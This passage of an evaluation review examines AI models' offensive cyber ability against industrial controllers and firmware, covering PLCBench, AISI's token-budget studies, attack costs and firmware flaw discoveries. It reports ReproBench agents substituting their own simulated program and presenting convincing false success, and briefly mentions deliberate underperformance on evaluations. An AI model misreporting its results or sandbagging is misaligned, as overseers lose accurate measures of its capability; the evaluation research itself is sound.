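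The equipment was also simulated in software. Keppler and colleagues caution that their simulation can't replace research on the proprietary firmware inside real protective relays. A model's success had no physical effect, unlike in *PLCBench* (2026), which used real controllers.

All five models are now out of date. The version of the paper that Keppler and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026 has the same models and scores, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models. Rerunning the CritLayer set-up might reveal little, because GPT-5.1 was already close to full marks on its live tasks. The plain set-up would be more interesting to rerun, because it would show whether newer models can manage without the tools, as Sonnet 4.5 did on some office-style networks.

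In their research poster *Cybersicherheit in digitalen Umspannwerken*, Keppler and Hagenmeyer plan to add more varied OT tasks and protocols to their tests. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* introduced Stormbreaker, a testbed for power systems and other OT. Its users can change the instructions, the tools or the environment and measure the effect of each change. The department warns that the usual practice of running different models through a fixed set of challenges varies only the model, and so may not show how a system will perform in use. The announcement includes no model scores.

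## One test on four industrial controllers

CritBench simulated its devices in software, so it couldn't show whether a model that can handle one piece of real industrial equipment can also handle another. In August 2026, researchers from Zhejiang University, Xi'an Jiaotong University and the University of Bristol published *PLCBench*, which runs the same tasks on four real programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that read a plant's sensors and operate its pumps, valves and heaters. All four controllers belong to the same domain by any ordinary definition, but three of the five models could communicate with two of them every time and never with the other two.

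### How the test worked

The controllers came from four manufacturers. The researchers connected each one to four simulated processes: a water tank, a heating process, a tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four linked tanks. Each of five models attempted every combination of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

Each run began with the model on a network where it could reach the controller, so it did not have to cross an office network first. The model received a short description of the process, a harmful condition to bring about and limited readings. Nobody told it how that particular controller communicated or how its program was organised. It had an hour and 100 actions, and it succeeded only if it held the process in the harmful condition for 30 seconds.

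The failures are easier to interpret than most. Before testing any model, the researchers checked that each of the 16 combinations of controller and process stayed stable for an hour when left alone. They also confirmed that the objective was achievable by reaching it with their own script, written with full knowledge of the set-up. They scored each run using network records and a log of the simulated process, both out of the model's reach, and ignored the model's own account of its progress. The records also show how far each run got.

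The researchers counted refusals as failures, so a model that refused a task could look incapable of it. Refusals are a poor explanation for differences between controllers, though, because the task description was the same for all four.

### Results by controller

The models met the final objective in 75 of the 240 runs, or 31.3%. GPT-5.5 met it in 38 of its 48 runs, and the other four models met it in 5 to 15 runs each.

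| Model | Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Controller 3 | Controller 4 | Objective met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 → 12 | 12 → 11 | 9 → 9 | 7 → 6 | 38 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 → 6 | 10 → 7 | 3 → 0 | 5 → 2 | 15 of 48 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 12 → 3 | 12 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 9 of 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 → 3 | 12 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 8 of 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 → 2 | 12 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 5 of 48 |
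| All five | 60 → 26 | 58 → 32 | 12 → 9 | 12 → 8 | 75 of 240 |

The first number in each cell is how many runs established working communication with the controller, and the second is how many went on to meet the objective. Each model had 12 runs per controller.

GPT-5.5 succeeded 12, 11, 9 and 6 times on the four controllers. Almost all of that decline comes from the communication step. Once GPT-5.5 could communicate with a controller, it met the objective in 38 of 40 runs. Its 50% success rate on the fourth controller therefore mostly reflects the communication step, which it completed in 7 of 12 runs.

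GPT-5.5 hadn't finished Cooling Tower by May, and OpenAI and AISI left the reason open. Its results in *PLCBench* suggest that it more likely stalled in the ordinary IT sections than in the industrial part. This inference is uncertain because the industrial part may well be harder than a single controller, and the two tests used different scaffolds.

Models also had difficulty beyond communication. In 62 runs, the model changed something the process depended on but never met the final objective. Success varied widely by process. On the first two controllers, the four models other than GPT-5.5 succeeded in 15 of 24 runs with the water tank but only 3 of 24 with the four linked tanks.

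The models' ranking also depends on what counts as success. DeepSeek V4 Pro pushed the process into a warning state for at least five seconds in 20 runs, and would rank third by that measure. It comes last in the table because it seldom reached the full objective and held it for 30 seconds.

### What a smaller test would have shown

Kimi K2.7, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro made 36 attempts between them on the third controller and never established communication. If the runs are independent, the formula for zero successes gives an upper limit of

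1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 8%

on their success rate at that step. On the first controller the same three models managed it in all 36 runs, and the same calculation in reverse gives a lower limit of 92%. Both limits are reasonable for the controller in question. An evaluator who owned only one of the two would have had a confident answer and no sign that the other controller would give the opposite one.

Testing two controllers may not reveal how much the results vary. An evaluator who chose the first and second would have seen these models communicate in 72 of 72 runs, and might have reported that even weaker models have no trouble communicating with industrial equipment. If the evaluator had chosen the third and fourth, the models would have communicated in 0 of 72 runs, and the evaluator might have reported that such models can't use industrial equipment at all. The corresponding limits on the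 success rate are at least 96% and at most 4%, while the rate across all four controllers is 50%. The other four possible pairs each include one easy and one hard controller, so any of them would have revealed the variation.

The final results would have been misleading in the same way. Across all five models, the first pair had 58 successes in 120 runs (48%) and the second had 17 in 120 (14%).

The 8% figure also assumes that the 36 runs were independent, which is hard to defend. All of them involved one of three models trying to communicate with the same device, and the simulated process behind the device probably makes little difference to that step. Each model had only 12 runs, which gives an upper limit of 22% for any one model.

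For industrial controllers in general, the relevant sample size is closer to four than to 240. The three models could communicate with two of the four controllers. A 95% interval for the share of all controllers they could communicate with is about 7% to 93%, and even that assumes the researchers picked the four at random from the controllers in use, which they didn't.

The results also cannot identify what made the last two controllers hard. The researchers had only one device of each type, and the devices differed at once in their internal software, how they communicated and the public tools available for them. The researchers therefore limit their conclusion to these particular set-ups.

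DFRLab's *OT Cyber Policy* (2024) describes a wider version of this problem. It argues that different industrial systems carry different risks, and that the available data on OT threats sample these systems poorly, partly because only some owners and sectors take part. An evaluator with money for 36 runs would usually learn more from nine runs on each of four controllers than from 36 on one. Nine failures in a row on a controller would leave an upper limit of 28% on the success rate there, much looser than the 8% from 36 failures, but the split between controllers would be obvious. The obstacle to testing this way is the cost of each extra controller.

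### What raised the success rate

The researchers ran another 60 attempts with a software controller that the models reached through one shared interface. All 60 established communication, and 30 (50%) met the final objective, compared with 31.3% on the real controllers.

The gain came entirely from the early part of the task, where the common interface helped more models reach the process. It didn't make them better at controlling it. Among runs that got as far as changing something the process depended on, 50% succeeded with the software controller and 54.7% with the real ones.

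Kimi, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek together met the objective in 13 of 36 runs on the software controller (three of the 36 used an earlier version of Kimi), 22 of 72 on the first two real controllers, and 0 of 72 on the last two. The simulation was a fairly good guide to results on the first two real controllers but not on the last two. This is probably partly because its interface was of the same type as the second controller's.

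More information about the process helped at a later point. The researchers repeated 90 runs on the first two controllers, leaving out the simple water tank, and gave the models more detailed readings. Successes rose from 38 to 57. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 18 of its runs both times, so the whole gain came from the other four models, which improved from 20 to 39 successes in 72 runs. Part of GPT-5.5's lead in the main test therefore came from its ability to manage with less information.

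### Whether specialised knowledge is a lasting barrier

The researchers conclude that difficulty with a controller's interface is "friction rather than a durable security boundary." Every combination of controller and process had at least one successful run, although no model had received the controller's details in advance. In their view, a capable model can increasingly work out during an attack what an attacker once had to learn beforehand.

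People have long expected, or at least hoped, that the opposite would be true of OT. Cary and Cebul, in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, called attacking industrial systems "a tall-order" because of their distinct structures and proprietary ways of communicating, though they thought machine learning could change this. The security company NCC Group stresses that work on such systems takes skills beyond traditional IT, including functional safety, the engineering of equipment to stay safe when something fails. The experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) agreed that the expertise and effort required had often discouraged attackers, but said that AI was dramatically lowering the barrier.

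The researchers are probably right about communication with the controller. Their case depends heavily on GPT-5.5, since the other models succeeded in only 2 of 96 runs on the last two controllers. But an attacker with a choice would use the strongest model available, and GPT-5.5 is no longer the strongest.

But the practitioners also argue that an attacker has to know which physical condition would do harm at a particular plant, and how the plant's safety systems would respond. *PLCBench* put the harmful condition in the task description, so it didn't test whether a model could identify one. The experiment with richer readings gives the practitioners some support. Better information about the process nearly doubled the weaker models' successes, so a lack of such information had been holding them back.

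A real intrusion shows how AI can supply some of this knowledge. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attacker who used Claude against a Mexican water utility in early 2026 and showed no meaningful knowledge of OT. Claude recognised, without any prompting about OT, that one system was a gateway to industrial equipment, but the attempt to get through it failed. Dragos, which sells OT security, concluded that current models don't give attackers new OT-specific capabilities but do reduce how much they need to know. The attacker never reached the controllers, so the intrusion isn't conclusive evidence of how well the need for specialised knowledge protects a plant.

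The need for site-specific knowledge also protects a plant only while attackers lack that knowledge. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), the head of Dragos, warned that state-backed groups were already mapping control loops, the cycles in which a controller reads sensors and adjusts equipment. These groups presumably think the information is worth having and that they can get it.

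Later laboratory work mostly points towards friction. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models met every objective in eight industrial scenarios and moved physical equipment. If the scenarios are counted as eight independent attempts, the lower limit on the success rate for similar scenarios would be about 69%. The results were much more uniform than those from the four controllers. The models may have been better or the scenarios easier, and eight scenarios in one laboratory are a small sample of industrial sites.

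Adapting an attack can take extra work even between closely related devices. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, described how researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one controller to another model by the same manufacturer. The work took hours, cost a few hundred dollars, and ended with a disabled device. The cost wouldn't deter a serious attacker, but someone would probably investigate a disabled controller in a working plant.

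### Missing operators and safety systems

*PLCBench* used real controllers with simulated water and heat. Each set-up had one controller, which the model tried to manipulate and which also contained the protective rules. Many hazardous plants also have separate safety systems, which the researchers recommend keeping independent of the controller. They didn't test damage to equipment or effects across a plant, and 30 seconds in an abnormal state might be harmless at one site and serious at another.

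The test also had no operators. In a staffed plant, someone might notice a strange reading and take over by hand, which could defeat many of the runs that counted as successes. But it would be unwise to rely on manual control for long. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports an industrial security survey in which only 15% of respondents said they could run their plants manually for more than 48 hours.

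Attacks with physical effects remain rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that the security vendor Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025. The low count could mean that plants are hard to attack, or that few attackers have tried. Most of those attacks also happened before the models in this test existed. By November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* was warning that attackers were already using AI to target industrial controllers.

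All these omissions make the test easier than attacking a real plant, but the limit of 100 actions made it harder. Of the 48 runs that found the third controller's service but never established communication, 40 used all 100 actions. Some of those 40 might have succeeded with more actions, so the upper limit of 8% may hold only for what three models could do in 100 actions.

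## How the token budget changes a measured failure

*PLCBench* limited the number of actions in each run, but most cyber evaluations limit tokens instead. A model that runs out of tokens scores zero, the same as one that never found a workable approach. AISI has measured how much scores rise when the token limit is raised.

### AISI's study of larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets roughly ten to a thousand times the common defaults. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to during training.

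Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, the researchers reused AISI's earlier runs of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones. Each model made five attempts at each cybersecurity task. On the other benchmarks, models made five attempts per task with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without. A model could keep submitting new answers during an attempt, and the researchers scored only the best one. This scoring suits hacking, where an attacker only has to get in once, better than it suits medicine.

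| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget, in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points |

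The rows are hard to compare because TerminalBench's budget grew by about a third and HealthBench's grew more than 600-fold. The small gain on TerminalBench mostly shows that its usual budget is already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts both software benchmarks at 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% by 10 million. Either figure is an accurate description of what extra tokens do for software tasks.

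The two large averages also have reported spreads of 11.0 and 10.4 points, almost as big as the gains themselves, so some models probably gained a great deal and others very little. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues give no average gain for the cyber benchmarks, but they report which models were still improving at the token limit. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. Outside cybersecurity, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, while results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

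"Still improving" is a low bar here. The researchers calculated

rate = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

and counted a model as improving if the rate was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling was enough. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, that is two extra successes in 355 attempts.

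AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* is more convincing. AISI ran the experiment with the security company Irregular and published it in March 2026. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded these as tasks the models couldn't solve.

### Why small budgets understate newer models most

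Extra tokens help a model only if it can use them productively. According to AISI, until late 2025 many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. A small budget made little difference to those models' results, since they would have failed with a larger one too.

McFadyen and colleagues found that, on the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't, solved the same tasks more often, and used fewer tokens to solve them. Their estimates imply that, for a task of average difficulty, the newest model's chance of solving it at least twice was about 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's. On tasks a model could solve, the success rate rose by about 22 points from the oldest model to the newest, and the number of output tokens needed fell to roughly a quarter.

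A small token budget can still handicap newer models, even though they need fewer tokens, because their extra successes were concentrated on the harder tasks, which tend to take the most tokens. On easy tasks, the handicap is presumably smaller. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run on each task with the time a skilled human would need, and found that the tokens required grow roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Any fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones only the newest models could have finished. No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones, which would take a human 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

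### Where extra tokens did little

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000-token budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. The HealthBench models had no tools and could only revise what they had written.

The models also left most of the larger budget unspent. Nearly every HealthBench attempt ended automatically because the model kept submitting the same answer, so the flat result comes mostly from attempts that stopped well short of 10 million tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget among ten shorter attempts, the chance that at least one reached a good score rose from 50% to 78%. The same change on TerminalBench raised success only from 66% to 72%. Evaluators who find that longer attempts don't help may still get better results by running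 more of them.

The effect of a larger token budget also varies within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared an offensive benchmark, Cybench, with a defensive one, BOTS v1, in which an agent investigates security records. Success on Cybench rose with token use. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek runs used. DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, but its runs were capped too low to test much of an increase.

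### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI also expresses cyber ability in hours. It assigns a human completion time to each task in its suite of narrow, self-contained exercises. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then works out how a model's success rate changes with human completion time. The model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks it would complete 80% of the time.

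AISI caps these estimates at 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what models can do. The cap keeps results comparable over time. Without it, the best models succeed so often that their success rate never falls to 80% within the suite, and AISI can't calculate a horizon. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap, so its failures on that task were due to the cap.

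In *More compute, more capability*, AISI used a different fitting method to estimate horizons at 50 million tokens. The frontier horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's rose from around 40 minutes to 4 hours. With twenty times the tokens, both horizons were six or seven times as long. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May. Unless AISI had since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted.

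The token budget also changed how fast models appeared to improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government planning its defences from the 2.5-million-token trend would have expected more time to prepare than one using the 50-million-token trend.

A separate study by Lyptus Research found a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon more than tripled, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, when its token budget increased fivefold, from 2 million to 10 million.

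Hours of human time are also an uneven measure of task difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, the same multiplier can represent very different improvements depending on where a model started.

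Each of AISI's estimates applies only to tasks "similar to those" in the suite. AISI's examples of the skills involved are reverse engineering and web exploitation, and they don't include industrial equipment or firmware. The suite also leaves out AISI's own cyber ranges, because there were only two of them in May. A 14-hour horizon is therefore not evidence that a model could do 14 hours of useful work on a pump controller, or in an office network with people defending it.

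### No fixed correction for an untested domain

An evaluator who tests a new domain only with small token budgets can't reliably correct the results by adding a standard allowance for the missing tokens. Suppose a model attempts ten firmware tasks with 1 million tokens each and fails them all. Adding FrontierMath's gain would put its success rate at about 12%, while adding SWE-Bench Pro's would leave it near zero. Neither benchmark's result gives any reason to think that firmware tasks are more like mathematics than software engineering, or the reverse. The gain also varies between models, which makes the allowance even less reliable.

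It's unclear how much a larger token budget helps with industrial equipment. AISI thinks extra tokens may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, and many OT systems don't log errors at all. But specialised tools can supply some of the missing feedback, as CritLayer did in the substation tests. A model with good tools might therefore benefit from a large budget that wouldn't help the same model with a plain shell. If so, the evaluator can't measure the effects of tools and tokens separately and add them.

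The upper limit on a success rate inferred from repeated failures also depends on the token budget. If a model had failed The Last Ones a thousand times with 10 million tokens per attempt, the limit would have been 0.3%, which would have been correct for that budget. The newer Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens.

The safer approach is to run at least a few tasks from the new domain at several budgets. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound. This was the case when the earlier Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, because its progress was still rising. If scores have stopped rising, the evaluator can check whether the attempts ran out of tokens or kept repeating the same steps. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this principle, by checking whether more compute still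 lets a model solve new tasks. A low score may also mislead because a model can deliberately underperform, which no budget fixes. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting this behaviour.

### What an attacker could afford

An evaluator setting a token budget has to decide which attacker to worry about and how much that attacker could pay. No attacker has unlimited tokens, so a test with a very large budget can exaggerate the danger. The search for a ceiling might also never end, because AISI found in its cyber tests that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. But a cap of 2.5 million tokens isn't realistic either.

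Attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. By AISI's figures, a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Almost any criminal could pay for several such runs, and a state could pay for thousands.

Lack of expertise may not limit spending for long. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without cyber expertise can now use AI agents to solve capture-the-flag tasks that novices found very difficult in 2025, even with a chatbot's help.

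Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, because failed runs also cost money. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded on Cooling Tower three times in ten, so at $85 a run, each success would cost about $280. Even at ten times the price per run, a success would have cost less than $3,000. Cost per success matters more to someone attacking thousands of small targets for a little money each than to someone who wants to attack one particular power station.

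Prices also fall quickly. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost $0.28 at advertised prices. A token budget that seems far too expensive when an evaluator sets it may therefore be normal a year later.

Attacking even a hard target with the newest models can cost little. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route in. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

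Zero Energy simulates a research company's IT network, but on physical equipment an attacker might run out of time or be noticed long before spending $50. It would therefore help if evaluators of industrial targets reported how many tokens a model used, how many times it acted on the equipment, and over how many hours.

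## Firmware: findings made outside a standard test

Much of the public evidence on firmware comes from people who ran a model on real code and announced what it found. These announcements are harder to interpret than test scores because they usually leave out the failures. Without a test, an evaluator also can't measure the effect of raising the token budget.

As of early December 2026, this evidence is thin. Anthropic and Google have described a few discoveries, the security company Forescout has published a study, and academics have run a handful of tests. Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview has headings for two cyber benchmarks, a test on the Firefox browser and external testing, but none for firmware. One card can't show what other developers or governments test, but the Frontier Model Forum's list of commonly evaluated skills has no entry for firmware either.

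### Anthropic's smartphone finding

Anthropic's red team published a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), on the same day as the card. The post lists "firmware vulnerabilities that let us root smartphones" among Mythos Preview's findings in closed-source software. Rooting a phone means taking full control of its operating system.

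They didn't name the phones or give the number of attempts, the cost or the amount of human help. They had good reason to withhold details, since nobody had yet fixed the flaws. They did publish digital fingerprints of at least two documents about their closed-source findings, and promised to release the documents after the fixes. Readers can then use the fingerprints to check that nobody has altered the documents, but not to find out how many phones the model failed on.

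If the finding is real, it proves that the ability exists in at least one case, with whatever help the team gave. It says very little about reliability. By the same reasoning as for a run of failures, the lowest success rate that gives at least a 5% chance of any success in n attempts is

p = 1 − 0.95^(1/n)

which is the one-sided 95% lower limit after a single success. One success in one attempt gives a lower limit of 5%, while one in 1,000 gives 0.005%. When nobody publishes n, all a reader can rule out is a success rate of zero.

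The cost is equally uncertain. Carlini and colleagues did publish figures for their search of one operating system, which took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but they warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The full search cost roughly 400 times as much, although it also produced several dozen other findings.

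One success also doesn't show how many devices a model can compromise. In *PLCBench*, three models communicated with two industrial controllers every time but never with two others. Even if a model succeeded every time on one phone, that would be weak evidence that it could succeed on a router.

An isolated discovery can still matter a great deal, because an attacker who wants one way into one popular phone may be willing to pay for 999 failed attempts. The phone's manufacturer should therefore take the April finding seriously, but it is of little use for estimating how many kinds of device are at risk.

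### A server flaw that two companies found

The best-documented discovery is a flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use in the firmware that starts a computer. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), Google's firmware security team found this critical flaw in May 2026 using a system built on its Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September.

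People did part of the work in both cases. Google's system filtered its candidate findings before an engineer saw them, and the team built a working demonstration in a laboratory. Anthropic's model worked from the source code alone and also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending it to the maintainers.

This is much stronger evidence than the smartphone sentence. The flaw is public, the maintainers have confirmed it, and two separate systems found it, which makes a fluke less likely. It is less clear how hard the flaw was to find. People missed it for 18 years, but The Hacker News reports that this part of the code had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, so perhaps few people were looking. A count of the firmware projects each system searched without success would be a better guide to reliability.

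The source code was also freely available, so the models were doing much the same work as on mainstream open-source software. The result is good evidence about other firmware built from public code, but weaker evidence about firmware whose manufacturer keeps the source code private.

### Why a lack of reports proves little

Google's system found the server flaw in May, but the public advisory did not appear until 22 October, and the two companies described AI's role only in late November. Both systems had found the flaw by September, but someone surveying the public record that month would have found no mention of it.

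A discovery reaches the public only if somebody tries, the model succeeds, and the finder publishes. Take some invented numbers for one type of device. There is a 50% chance that anyone has tried, a capable model would succeed 80% of the time, and 20% of successes are public by now. The chance of a public report is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 8%

so there would be no report 92% of the time even with a capable model, against 100% with an incapable one.

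Criminals and intelligence agencies have reason to keep the flaws they find secret. Even a well-meaning finder may have nobody to report to. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices*, describes a Forescout project that tested generally available models on a limited budget and found flaws in products with no vendor left to fix them. Publishing such a flaw warns the owners but also tells attackers about a weakness that may never be patched.

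Even where a vendor exists, a fix can be slow to arrive. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the EDK II fix could take months to reach machines in use. Someone who finds such a flaw may reasonably want to withhold the details for some of that time.

### Studies that counted something

Forescout reported both how many flaws it found and how many pieces of software it examined. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports that the company's researchers used a specialised AI scaffold on ten popular pieces of networking software for embedded devices, the small computers inside other products. They found 99 flaws in 90 hours and estimated that the same work would have taken nine months without AI. The work covered only networking software, which is one component of a device's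 firmware.

An older study, *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), examined whole firmware images, the packages of files that a device runs. It used DeepSeek-V3.1 in a framework called FIRMHIVE, in which agents split up the files and delegate parts of the job to further agents. The system raised 1,802 alerts on a public collection of firmware, an average of 36.8 per image, which implies about 49 images.

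The researchers checked 200 of the alerts that FIRMHIVE had classified as real and confirmed 142 (71%). At that rate, about 1,280 of all 1,802 such alerts would be real flaws. They counted a flaw as real even if an attacker would need a valid login to use it. Of 100 alerts that FIRMHIVE had rejected, 26 turned out to be real.

With four more general agent set-ups, the same model raised only 1.1 to 2.1 alerts per image. FIRMHIVE also used 7 to 83 times as many tokens, so its framework can't explain all of this large apparent elicitation gap. The comparison also counts alerts, not confirmed flaws.

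A conventional analysis tool, Mango, raised 1,109 alerts on the same collection. FIRMHIVE raised 1,206 alerts for the types of flaw that Mango looks for, only about 9% more. Most of FIRMHIVE's advantage came from other types of flaw. Specialists could therefore already automate part of what looks like a new AI ability in firmware.

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to find flaws in what they call small but real-world firmware. They did not name the products or give details while vendors worked on fixes. They reported around 200 distinct crashes in Linux and more than 200 suspected flaws across about 25 web applications, but for firmware they gave no number of devices, attempts or confirmed flaws. The firmware result is further proof that the ability exists, and the paper describes the help involved more fully.

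People gave the agent substantial help. They set up the analysis tools, insisted that the agent validate its findings, and handled the physical devices. The agent once asked the researchers to buy a piece of test equipment and recommended brands and models.

### How often agents reproduce known flaws

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic test, measured whether agents could reproduce known flaws rather than discover new ones. It used 30 published flaws in routers, cameras and other devices from 14 vendors. Each agent was given only a flaw's public reference number. It then had to find the firmware, get the relevant part running on a computer, and show that the flaw was there, all without human help. Five models made three attempts at each flaw, for 450 runs.

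| How the run ended | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the flaw on the real firmware | 16 | 3.6% |
| Replaced the real firmware with a simulation | 204 | 45.3% |
| Failed to get the firmware running | 93 | 20.7% |
| Failed to obtain the right firmware | 75 | 16.7% |
| Failed to unpack it, or analysed the wrong files | 36 | 8.0% |
| Hit a fault in the test environment | 15 | 3.3% |
| Unaccounted for in the published categories | 11 | 2.4% |

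The 16 successes cover 8 of the 150 combinations of flaw and model (5.3%), and only five different flaws.

In the 204 simulated runs, the agent wrote its own program with the same kind of flaw and demonstrated the flaw there, often with convincing output. An evaluator who accepted the agents' reports without checking which program had run could have recorded a success rate closer to 50% than 4%. For the same reason, announced discoveries warrant caution unless a vendor or maintainer has confirmed them.

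The low success rate is weak evidence that the models can't analyse firmware, because at least 111 runs stopped before the agent had the right files to analyse. Some agents gave up without trying to get them. For one flaw, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable, but in the other run it checked and found the firmware on a public server. A better prompt might have led more agents to check.

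The test was easier in one respect because He and colleagues selected flaws with obtainable firmware and plenty of public information. These flaws may also have been in the models' training data, which can't be true of a newly announced zero-day.

GLM-5.2 reproduced 5 of the 30 flaws and GPT-5.5 reproduced one, which is surprising because GPT-5.5 had done far better on AISI's corporate range and had easily led *PLCBench*. The gap may be luck, since GLM-5.2 would come out at least this far ahead about 10% of the time if the two models were equally good at reproducing flaws. But GLM-5.2 also had the highest average score for partial progress. He et al. attribute its results to persistence in obtaining firmware and better back-up plans, not stronger reasoning. They used the same scaffold for every model, and a different one might change the ranking.

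### Which skills plausibly carry over

The case that capability in mainstream software transfers to firmware rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, though the argument is fairly good. Much firmware contains open-source components, and a model that can find flaws in a public library should be able to find them in the copy inside a router. The EDK II discovery is consistent with this reasoning.

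Skill at analysing compiled programs without their source code should also carry over to firmware. Compilation turns readable source code into processor instructions, so someone who has only the compiled program has to work backwards. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview reconstructing plausible source code from such programs, and they credit the same ability for its findings in closed-source browsers, operating systems and smartphone firmware. AISI's narrow cyber tasks include this kind of reverse engineering, so good results on them are some reason to expect ability on firmware.

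However, the skill depends on tools. Bajaj and colleagues found that models were poor at finding flaws in compiled Windows drivers until a separate program converted the code into a more readable form, and that agents were less effective on firmware when they lacked similar tools. Firmware may be harder for these tools to handle than desktop software. *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware* (2026) notes that firmware mixes programming languages, hardware-specific libraries and code for different processors.

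Bajaj and colleagues conclude that their general workflow carries over to all their targets, including firmware. This is an experienced team's judgement rather than a measurement, because they give no firmware count. Measuring transfer would require running the same models on matched sets of firmware and mainstream tasks, which neither they nor the ReproBench and FIRMHIVE teams did.

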